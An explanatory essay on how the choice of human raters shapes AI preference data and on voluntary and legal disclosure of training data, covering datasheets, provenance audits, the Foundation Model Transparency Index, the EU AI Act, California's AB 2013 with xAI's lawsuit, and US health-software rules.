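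### People, platforms and prompts

LMArena's visitors and Anthropic's workers had different reasons for choosing replies, so the data don't show that LMArena attracts people who care less about safety. An LMArena visitor who asks for a sexual story presumably wants one and has no reason to vote for a refusal. Anthropic asked some of its workers to provoke the model and identify the more harmful reply, so their choices followed an assignment. The same person could easily make both kinds of choice. LMArena's votes on refusals also come mainly from people who ask for things like sexual stories, who may be a small part of its visitors and a smaller part of the public.

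The way a developer generates the answers also affects what a dataset measures. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM took its answers from 21 models, so the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", so they differed in topic and outlook.

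That second method explains the strange result for sustainability. About 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental causes is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty. In the examples Movva and colleagues examined, sustainability was irrelevant to the request. A person who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a lecture on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even when someone asks about it. It would then reflect the preferences of people who dislike the subject, although the rater pool may have included few of them.

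Community Alignment records who made each choice, so it also allows comparisons between different people on the same platform. Ziems and colleagues report that it has 15,000 participants, recruited through the polling company YouGov. Movva and colleagues found 17 cases in which a feature's effect differed significantly between demographic groups. Five of these differences were by country, five by political views, four by education, two by gender and one by age. For example, people with different political views reacted differently to sustainability and to spiritual reflections.

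Individual raters disagreed most about formatting. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. So feedback depends on who the raters are even when the platform stays the same, although much of the difference concerns matters less important than politics.

### Whose choices put a model first

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of test, in which people chose between finished models. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, the participant typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a number from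 1 to 100.

The models' ranking changed with the people who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia. The ranking also changed with the topic of conversation. Another model, Zephyr, did well in conversations about controversial issues and poorly when participants could talk about anything. Random samples of 100 people produced quite different orders among the top ten models, so some of the differences between regions are probably due to chance.

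Different groups tended to raise different subjects. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people elsewhere. But the subjects still overlapped a lot between groups, and most clusters of closely similar messages came from a mix of people at least as varied as a random sample. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, and people still differed in which replies they preferred.

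Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving one group "the seat of power":

1. They drew a sample of people from one country, such as 100 men or 20 people of any background.
2. The model with the highest average rating in that sample became the only model available.
3. They calculated how satisfied the whole population would be with it, and how satisfied particular groups would be, such as women and non-binary people together.
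4. They repeated the draw many times and compared the spread of outcomes for each kind of sample.

Small samples more often picked a model that the population liked less. In the American data, a sample of 100 men also did worse for the population than a representative sample of 100, which was at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

Samples of 100 white people appeared to serve the American population as a whole slightly better than representative samples did, but they left non-white people worse off. This may be because white people are the majority, and an all-white sample identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement and miss that non-white people were worse off.

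Researchers could not have found a model that suited everyone, whichever raters they sampled. Even the most popular model in the American data won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, though this was well above the 25% expected by chance.

The experiment selects among existing models, which is simpler than training one, and those models are now old. All participants spoke English and joined the study through Prolific. Changing a sample's makeup can satisfy one group more and another less. This finding doesn't depend on which models were available, but the size of the effect might.

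### How little demographics say about one person

Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing a rater's age, sex, race and education hardly helped to predict her ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters had judged 21,632 texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text and the rater's four traits, or from the text and the rater's ID number.

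For raters in the model's training data, the four traits improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID number did not improve predictions further. For raters outside the training data, the traits barely helped.

Even the small gain from the traits was misleading, because it came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. For these people, a demographic description identified the individual, just as an ID number would. The traits brought no consistent improvement for people with common profiles.

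These results are strong evidence that one member of a group can't represent the group. A company that recruits only one rater from each demographic category will mostly learn those raters' individual tastes. The results also explain why agreement within Ali's groups was so low.

A difference between groups that is too small to predict one person's choice can still change which answer the majority prefers, so these results don't show that a group's overall influence is negligible. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer brief answers. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in choices. But if both answers started out equally likely, a chatbot trained on the first group at β = 0.1 would give the brief answer 88% of the time, and one trained on the second group would give it 12% of the time. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that results for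 whole groups may differ from their results for individuals.

They also tested only four traits. They did not test religion, country or political views, although political views mattered in the studies by Ali and Movva. They cite research which found that raters' characteristics explain less than 10% of the variation in ratings in several datasets of this kind.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also points to modest differences. Ten people per scenario chose the better of two ways to act, such as one that showed a particular personality trait and one that did not. Demographic groups chose the action with the trait at similar rates. However, most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, and two groups can choose a trait equally often overall while disagreeing about when it is appropriate.

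### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these studies treat a rating as a sign of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PluriHarms, people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

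The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had rated identical material inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. These figures cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings lack a real opinion behind them. Four-fifths of the similar pairs in PRISM had scores less than 15 points apart.

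In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also judged requests more leniently, scoring them about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. A routine quality check can therefore change whose judgement a model learns, even if it leaves the demographic balance of the pool unchanged.

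The raters who failed the check may not have been wrong. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, because the scale ends there. Someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give a second score 15 points away from her first. Part of the link between strictness and consistency may therefore come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

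Their findings weaken the comparisons between groups less than one might expect. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so careless answering by one group is unlikely to explain the differences that Ali and colleagues found. Random errors usually make real differences between groups harder to detect. If that happened here, the groups' settled opinions could differ more than their ratings suggest. The findings do more to weaken arguments that treat every disagreement as a conflict of values, since some disagreements come from people who would have answered differently an hour later.

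### What the remedies cost

Keeping every rating is the best-supported remedy in these studies. It requires several raters per answer, so OpenAI did not use it for most of its InstructGPT comparisons. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly $1.10 for each answer a person judged. Using one rater per answer would have cost about a third as much.

Training on all the toxicity ratings caused no clear loss of general ability. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the seven models' scores changed by between −1.8 and +2.5 percentage points, with an average close to zero. Toxicity fell by 0.159 in models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, compared with 0.243 in models trained on toxicity alone. The models trained on both aims were also no more emotionally aware than those trained on emotional awareness alone.

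Representative sampling is affordable but hard to arrange outside a few countries. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying the minimum sample of 300 people would cost a little over £3,000. Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States, and even these needed some correction. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which uses representative samples to compare models, began with the same two countries.

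Developers can also correct particular preferences after collecting them. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena conversations where their refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not change significantly. The same correction moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in LMArena's ranking. This works, but the developer is overruling the voters, which is easier to defend when the model refused to help with a crime than when it refused a merely risqué request.

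Letting a model adapt to each user avoids some of these conflicts. Movva and colleagues personalized only the choice between paragraphs and lists. They left out political preferences because adapting to those could put users in an echo chamber. Personalizing with 16 conversations from a person raised the AUC for predicting that person's later choices by up to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, and it requires a record of which choices came from the same person.

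The cheapest proposal for replacing missing raters is to have a language model rate as if it were someone of their age, sex or ethnicity. The evidence that this works is poor. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that such instructions shift all of a model's ratings up or down, in a direction not reliably related to the group's real opinions. The instructions brought the models' politeness ratings closer to those of human raters, but mainly because the models had been scoring everything too low. Only 5 of the 11 demographic descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that giving a model more details about a rater can reduce its agreement with people.

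A model used in place of human raters also agrees with some groups of people more than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with the people who had labelled several content-moderation datasets. On most of the datasets, the models' judgements were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

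## Voluntary records of where data came from

Ali and colleagues could compare women's ratings with men's because they had recorded who gave each one. Most people who obtain a dataset get no such record and have to piece one together from whatever the supplier has published. Since 2018, researchers have designed several standard forms for recording this information. Completing them is mostly voluntary, and a form can contain only what its author knows and is willing to write down.

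### The main forms

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover seven stages of a dataset's life: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they share it and who maintains it.

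Several questions require the creator to say who made the dataset, "on behalf of which entity", and, if it is a sample, what the larger set is. Others cover the size of each subpopulation, how much crowdworkers earned, and whether anything about the collection could lead to unfair treatment of a group.

Creators are supposed to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers. They tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

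Datasheets are meant for data of every kind, so other forms record more detail in particular fields. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* for language data in 2018. These describe the people whose words are in the data and the people who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues cite the proposal for its point that a labeller's native language or social class may matter, which a general datasheet could miss.

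CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, covers rater pools. Its questions are about whose perspectives a task needs, whether the developer screened any out, what the workers earned and what happened when they disagreed. InstructGPT's screening test and Anthropic's preference for prolific workers would belong in such a record.

The international project STANDING Together issued 29 recommendations on health data in 2024, after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for organizations that publish data, which should explain which groups are missing and why. The other eleven are for people who use the data, and include checking how well a model works for groups at risk of harm. This division is sensible because a hospital can't test models that others will later build with its records.

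Shorter forms take less work to fill in but can leave out more. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) lists sources to choose from, including paid crowdsourcing, "Vendor Collection Efforts" and "Unknown". It leaves space to describe each source, but a developer who names only the vendor doesn't disclose whom the vendor hired.

### A datasheet for the kidney model

Suppose the VA and DeepMind had completed a datasheet for the veterans' records used to develop the kidney model. The table shows how they might have answered five of its questions, in shortened form.

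| Question | Likely answer | What a hospital could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf did someone create the data? | The VA's, for treating veterans | Most patients served in the armed forces |
| How large is each subpopulation? | Women are 6.38% of patients | Accuracy for women needs a separate check |
| How did the creators acquire each piece of information? | From tests and treatments that VA staff ordered | An injury appears only if someone measured creatinine |
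| Is any information missing? | Results of tests that nobody ordered | Some injuries may be missing |
| Could the data's composition affect future uses? | Yes, where a group has few patients | Predictions for women may be worse |

These answers would have been a useful warning to a hospital that knew nothing about the model. But the researchers had already published the share of women and the model's lower accuracy for them. Anyone who read both facts would probably have concluded that the model needed more women in its training data.

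Cao's experiments suggest that this remedy would not have been enough, and that the way the VA treats women is the more likely cause of the gap. A reader could infer this possibility from the third and fourth answers, but those answers would be true of any hospital. The VA could have given the same answers whether its doctors tested women as often as men or half as often.

Anyone with access to the records could have found such a difference by calculating how many creatinine tests women and men received per day in hospital, and could have added the result to the datasheet. But none of the standard questions requires this figure, so someone would first have to suspect that it mattered. Only tests of the model could show how much the difference affected predictions.

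Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and is not meant to show that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. It may still expose a bad measure. A datasheet for the insurance score would have had to list the next year's spending as the label, and a hospital looking for its sickest patients could have objected before buying. But only a comparison with medical records could show how many sicker patients the score missed.

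### Tracing data that has changed hands

A careful record helps only if it stays with the data. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organization or software system to another. They propose recording each transfer as it happens, along with the decisions that depend on the data. A datasheet, by contrast, describes a dataset at one point in time, and Gebru and colleagues don't intend it for tracking later movements or versions.

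The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, has tried to reconstruct such histories afterwards. For its first audit, in 2023, legal and machine-learning experts examined more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. They traced each dataset from the website hosting it back to its creators and their sources, and recorded its licence, which sets the terms on which others may use it.

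Popular hosting sites omitted dataset licences at a rate of more than 70%, and the error rate was above 50%. A licence is short, has legal consequences and is fairly easy to copy correctly, though it doesn't show whose words or judgements are in a dataset. If hosting sites so often omit licences or get them wrong, they are unlikely to be better at preserving a careful note about how raters were recruited.

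A larger audit in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video from 659 organizations in 67 countries. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013, because datasets from the places that already dominated had grown too. Since 2019, web crawls, social media and AI-generated material had become the main sources of speech and video data. An organization that assembles a dataset from such sources may know very little about the people in it.

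The group also examined 14,000 websites that supply common training collections. Between 2023 and 2024, many of them began to prohibit the crawlers that AI companies use to copy web pages. The new restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. If newspapers close their sites to crawlers while shops leave theirs open, a later crawl will contain text from a different mix of writers, but the developer can still describe it as "publicly available web data".

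### Who fills in the forms, and who reads them

Supporters of these forms often describe them as widely used. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022), which adapts the idea to libraries and museums, cites "widespread adoption", including in the submission rules of research conferences, but gives no count. Gebru and colleagues reported in 2020 that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying out datasheets internally, but this doesn't show how many the companies completed.

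Better figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions there. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the site recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on social impact, biases and limitations, which would help a reader find a hidden population, received the smallest share of the text, about 2%.

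A small experiment suggests that documentation can help engineers notice ethical problems in data. In 2021 Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems. Eleven of them also had a datasheet describing the data. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. However, the engineers knew that a researcher was listening, and noticing a problem is easier than persuading an employer to delay a product because of it. There is much less evidence on whether hospitals, insurers or other buyers ever reject a model because of its documentation.

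### What the leading developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 yes-or-no disclosure items. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The developers averaged about 41 out of 100.

Twelve of the items concern how a developer acquired its data, and five concern the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. The table shows the share of these items that each company satisfied.

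| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The companies have since replaced most of the models behind these scores, but data was also among the least transparent areas in the 2023 and 2024 editions. The average total was 58 in 2024. Much of the fall since then may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers made several others stricter.

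Some companies clearly did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and in 2025 it gave no figure. Meta stopped publishing its instructions for creating data. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, only 30% of the companies the center contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports for six of the others from public information, and these scored on average about half as much as the reports companies wrote themselves. A low score can therefore mean either that a company had little to show or that it didn't cooperate.

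### A perfect score that reveals nothing about raters

Three of the twelve items on acquiring data deal with people hired to write or judge text: who supplied their work, what instructions they received and how they were treated. For o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for all three. In its documentation, OpenAI says only that some of the data came from its users or from "human trainers and researchers". In 2022, by contrast, it published the nationalities, ages and education of the InstructGPT contractors who answered its survey.

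None of the index's 100 items covers the demographics of raters, so the index can't show whether any developer now publishes them. The item on working conditions requires developers to disclose workers' pay, any legal or other protections they have, and each country where at least 25% of them live. A company whose raters were spread evenly over five countries would not have to name any of those countries. A company can also earn the point by stating that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated.

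IBM earned all three points without describing any raters. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company said the questions did not apply because it had acquired no new human-generated data for its Granite models. The index's rules give credit for a clear answer like this. But IBM also licensed data from Scale, the labelling company that supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, and the report doesn't say what that data contained.

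IBM also used other companies' models to write training examples, including some meant to teach Granite to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Two of those models were versions of Mistral's Mixtral. If human raters helped to shape Mixtral, some of their preferences may have reached Granite through Mixtral's answers. Tracing those preferences would require records from Mistral, but when a newer Mistral model was assessed for the index, the company satisfied none of the items on data. So a developer can disclose every source it used directly and still be unable to say whose judgement its model learned.

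Letting the public download a model does not solve this problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable downloadable models. None came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires for an AI system to count as open source. Fuller disclosure is possible, though, and Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released a national model with its data and training code.

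### Do business customers make a difference?

The four developers in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM makes the same connection in its advertising, warning customers about rival models trained on pirated data.

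This is a plausible way for voluntary disclosure to spread, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 17% and 0% on data. Customers may also care about only some kinds of disclosure. A bank that fears a copyright lawsuit has reason to ask about pirated books, but it may not think to ask who judged the chatbot's answers to people in debt.

### Cost

Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always takes time to complete, and they expect teams to do it only if it fits the way they already work. Data that change daily are even harder to document, since each update could make the datasheet's answers out of date.

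The extra cost of recording where preference data came from looks small. Lambert describes a fairly small contract worth about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. The labelling company already has to recruit, instruct and pay its workers, so it should know where they live and how many choices each one made. An optional survey of their backgrounds would cost little more. Reconstructing the same facts years later would cost far more and might be impossible. The Data Provenance Initiative needed a team of specialists to recover even basic facts about public datasets.

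### Trade secrets

Anthropic's entries in the index describe the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. Google argues more specifically that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data by planting misleading material where they expect the company to collect text. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their sources, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a datasheet can create legal risks for an organization.

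These are serious reasons not to publish an exact list of websites. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the ages, countries and education of a rater pool, since those details would not help an attacker or a novelist suing over a pirated book. Instructions to raters are more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them what behaviour a company is trying to produce. However, OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022, and its business survived. Naming a supplier could also help a rival hire the same scarce experts.

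Lambert writes that the standard terms of labelling contracts often prohibit developers from releasing the data they buy. A developer could negotiate an exception for summary figures, or at least say that a contract prevents disclosure. IBM cited such a contract when it declined to reveal what it paid one of its suppliers, and the index gave it credit.

Developers could also allow confidential audits. IBM let an outside firm, Schellman, inspect its training data as part of a certification. An auditor could check a description of a rater pool in the same way and publish only the conclusion. The public would have to trust an auditor the developer pays, but could at least learn whether the record exists.

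### The raters' privacy

Detailed demographics can identify people, especially in small groups. Two sexes, five age bands and ten countries make 100 combinations, so in a pool of 40 raters, many would be the only person with their combination. In InstructGPT's survey, seven nationalities had a single respondent each, and a colleague might well have known who they were.

Raters may also refuse to answer, or fear losing work over an answer about their politics. Gebru and colleagues recognize that privacy often prevents dataset creators from obtaining such details, and suggest that aggregate figures may sometimes be enough. A company could publish separate totals for age, sex and country, without showing how they combine, and merge any group that has only a few members. Researchers couldn't then study, for example, older women from one country, but they could still see if a pool had nobody over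 65.

Totals of this kind should count choices as well as people. The labelling company can calculate them without giving the developer anyone's name, using random codes to mark which choices came from the same person. Codes don't fully protect raters' privacy, because someone who rates hundreds of conversations may reveal a lot about herself in what she types. That is a reason to restrict access to the individual records, but a company can still publish the totals.

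## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Companies can ignore datasheets and transparency scores, so some governments have made disclosure compulsory. The European Union has one set of rules for AI systems it considers high-risk and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California requires developers of AI that generates text, images and other content to post a summary of their training data. Since January 2025 the US government has required makers of certified health-record software to explain the predictive tools in it, but that requirement is about to end.

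Someone looking for a hidden population would benefit from knowing which institution supplied the data, whom the data cover and who rated the model's answers. None of these laws requires developers to publish all three, and none explicitly requires them to describe the raters.

### Europe's standard for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for hiring, lending or sorting emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a web page with the text as amended up to July 2026, lists what developers must deal with when they manage their data. The list includes:

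- the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting them
- preparation of the data, such as labelling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- likely biases, and gaps that would prevent the developer from complying with the Act

The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and suit the place and circumstances of its use.

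Article 10 therefore covers bad labels as well as people missing from the data. The clause on assumptions would have required the maker of the insurance score to acknowledge that it was using spending as a proxy for sickness. The clause on circumstances would require a developer to consider whether data from a Boston teaching hospital suit a rural clinic. Developers must also manage labelling properly, but Article 10 doesn't specifically require them to record who the labellers were.

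However, the standard is vague because Article 10 sets no threshold for "sufficiently". Even a perfectly representative sample of veterans would contain few women. Checking how well data represent ethnic groups also requires information that European privacy law protects. The original Article 10 let developers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a.

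Article 10 also doesn't require developers to publish anything. Under the Act as passed in 2024, developers must keep a technical file for regulators that covers where the data came from. They must also give buyers some information about the data where appropriate. A regulator could use the file to find a hidden population, but patients and outside researchers have no right to see the file.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly to delay them. Under the proposal, they would start by December 2, 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and by August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Omnibus has since amended the Act. Under the proposed timetable, developers don't yet have to comply with Article 10.

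### Europe's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the same Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". New models have needed a summary since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.

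The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as an example of the people the summaries should help, and the template asks for information useful to them. Developers name the largest public datasets they used and list the websites from which they copied the most material, normally the top 10% of domains. A novelist can check that list for a site that hosts pirated books. Developers also state whether they used licensed data, data from their users or AI-generated material.

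The list of websites is less useful for working out whose writing a model learned from. Researchers could count the domains from each country, but a domain name doesn't identify the writers. A list of the biggest sites also leaves out the small ones that may hold most of the writing in a minority language or about a rare illness.

The template requires even less information about raters. Preference data bought from a labelling company normally count as a private dataset, which a developer can usually describe in general terms without naming the supplier. The summary is supposed to cover later stages of training too, so a developer should mention such data, but it doesn't have to report who the raters were.

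### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, became law in September 2024, and developers had to comply by January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether or not they pay for it. According to the text published by FindLaw, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that includes:

1. their sources or owners
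2. how they further the purpose of the system
3. how many data points they contain, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points or, for labelled data, the types of labels
5. whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
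9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
10. when the data were collected
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated by a computer

A developer could address every required item without revealing who supplied its feedback data. In an invented example, a developer buys two million comparisons of chatbot answers from a labelling company. It posts an entry for "human feedback purchased from a third party" and gives the number as one to ten million. The entry says that the labels show which answer a person preferred, that the data date from 2024 to 2026 and that they make the system more helpful. It also briefly covers copyright, personal information, aggregate consumer information, cleaning, the date of first use and synthetic data. The entry would be the same whether the raters were 40 doctors in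 Boston or 4,000 students in Manila.

If a regulator objected that "a third party" doesn't identify the source, a developer that bought the comparisons outright could argue that naming itself as the owner is enough, because the first item covers sources *or* owners. The fourth item comes closest to covering the raters, but it includes only the types of labels they applied.

The law also doesn't cover several of the systems that have caused the most concern. It applies only to generative AI, so the maker of a score that predicts medical spending doesn't have to post anything about its training data. It also exempts military systems available only to federal agencies, which could include AI triage software of the kind DARPA is funding. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems too.

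AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### What OpenAI and xAI have posted

OpenAI has posted one summary that groups the data for all its systems by broad type of source. Popular AI lists these types as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting the data around 2018.

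The mention of human trainers adds almost nothing to what the company had already disclosed voluntarily for o3. The summary combines all the company's systems, so readers can't tell whether the people who trained its latest model resemble those who trained earlier ones.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also describes its data in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could learn from such a summary where to look for her drawings, but not whether xAI used a particular one. A Kenyan nurse who wants to know whether anyone from a clinic like hers judged the chatbot's medical advice would not even learn where to look.

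California does not appear to have challenged either summary as inadequate, so nobody knows how much detail it could successfully demand. Weak enforcement may therefore explain the summaries' vagueness as much as the law's wording does.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, and posted its summary the next day. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company claims that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continues.

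Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. In its trade secrets claim, xAI had argued in general terms that datasets can be valuable because rivals don't know about them. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Bernal accepted that this was possible but found that xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He also found the vagueness claim premature, noting that xAI used the word "dataset", which it had called unclear, throughout its complaint.

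The argument about speech was closer. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain the three tests that American courts may apply when a law makes a company publish information:

- *Strict scrutiny* requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
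- The *Zauderer test*, named after a Supreme Court case, also applies to commercial speech and is the easiest to pass. The disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test because the Supreme Court has used that test only for misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

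xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional claims undecided.

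California's lawyers answer the trade-secret claim by stressing that the law requires only high-level descriptions. But the more general the descriptions are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone choose an AI system. Bernal thought it "strained credulity", in PPC Land's words, to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. That seems right about training data in general, but OpenAI's summary would give a consumer little basis for choosing its model over a competitor's.

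### Source attributes in hospital software

The American rule for clinical software was much more specific about the covered population. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department that runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

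The 2024 HTI-1 rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, to give its users 31 pieces of information called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of their removal, explains that these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds that developers had to identify uses the tool was not intended for and write in plain language.

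HTI-1 also required developers to state which patients the training data included or excluded, how well the data represented different demographic groups, and how relevant the data were to the setting where clinicians would use the tool. For the kidney model built on veterans' records, this statement would have shown that the data included few women, but, like a datasheet, it would not have shown whether the VA treated women differently from men.

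The required description of demographics had to cover, at a minimum, the characteristics that the model used as inputs, so a developer that left race out of its model, as the maker of the insurance score did, could argue that it didn't have to report how well its data represented different races. For some other attributes, such as the results of outside testing, a developer could state that the information was unavailable.

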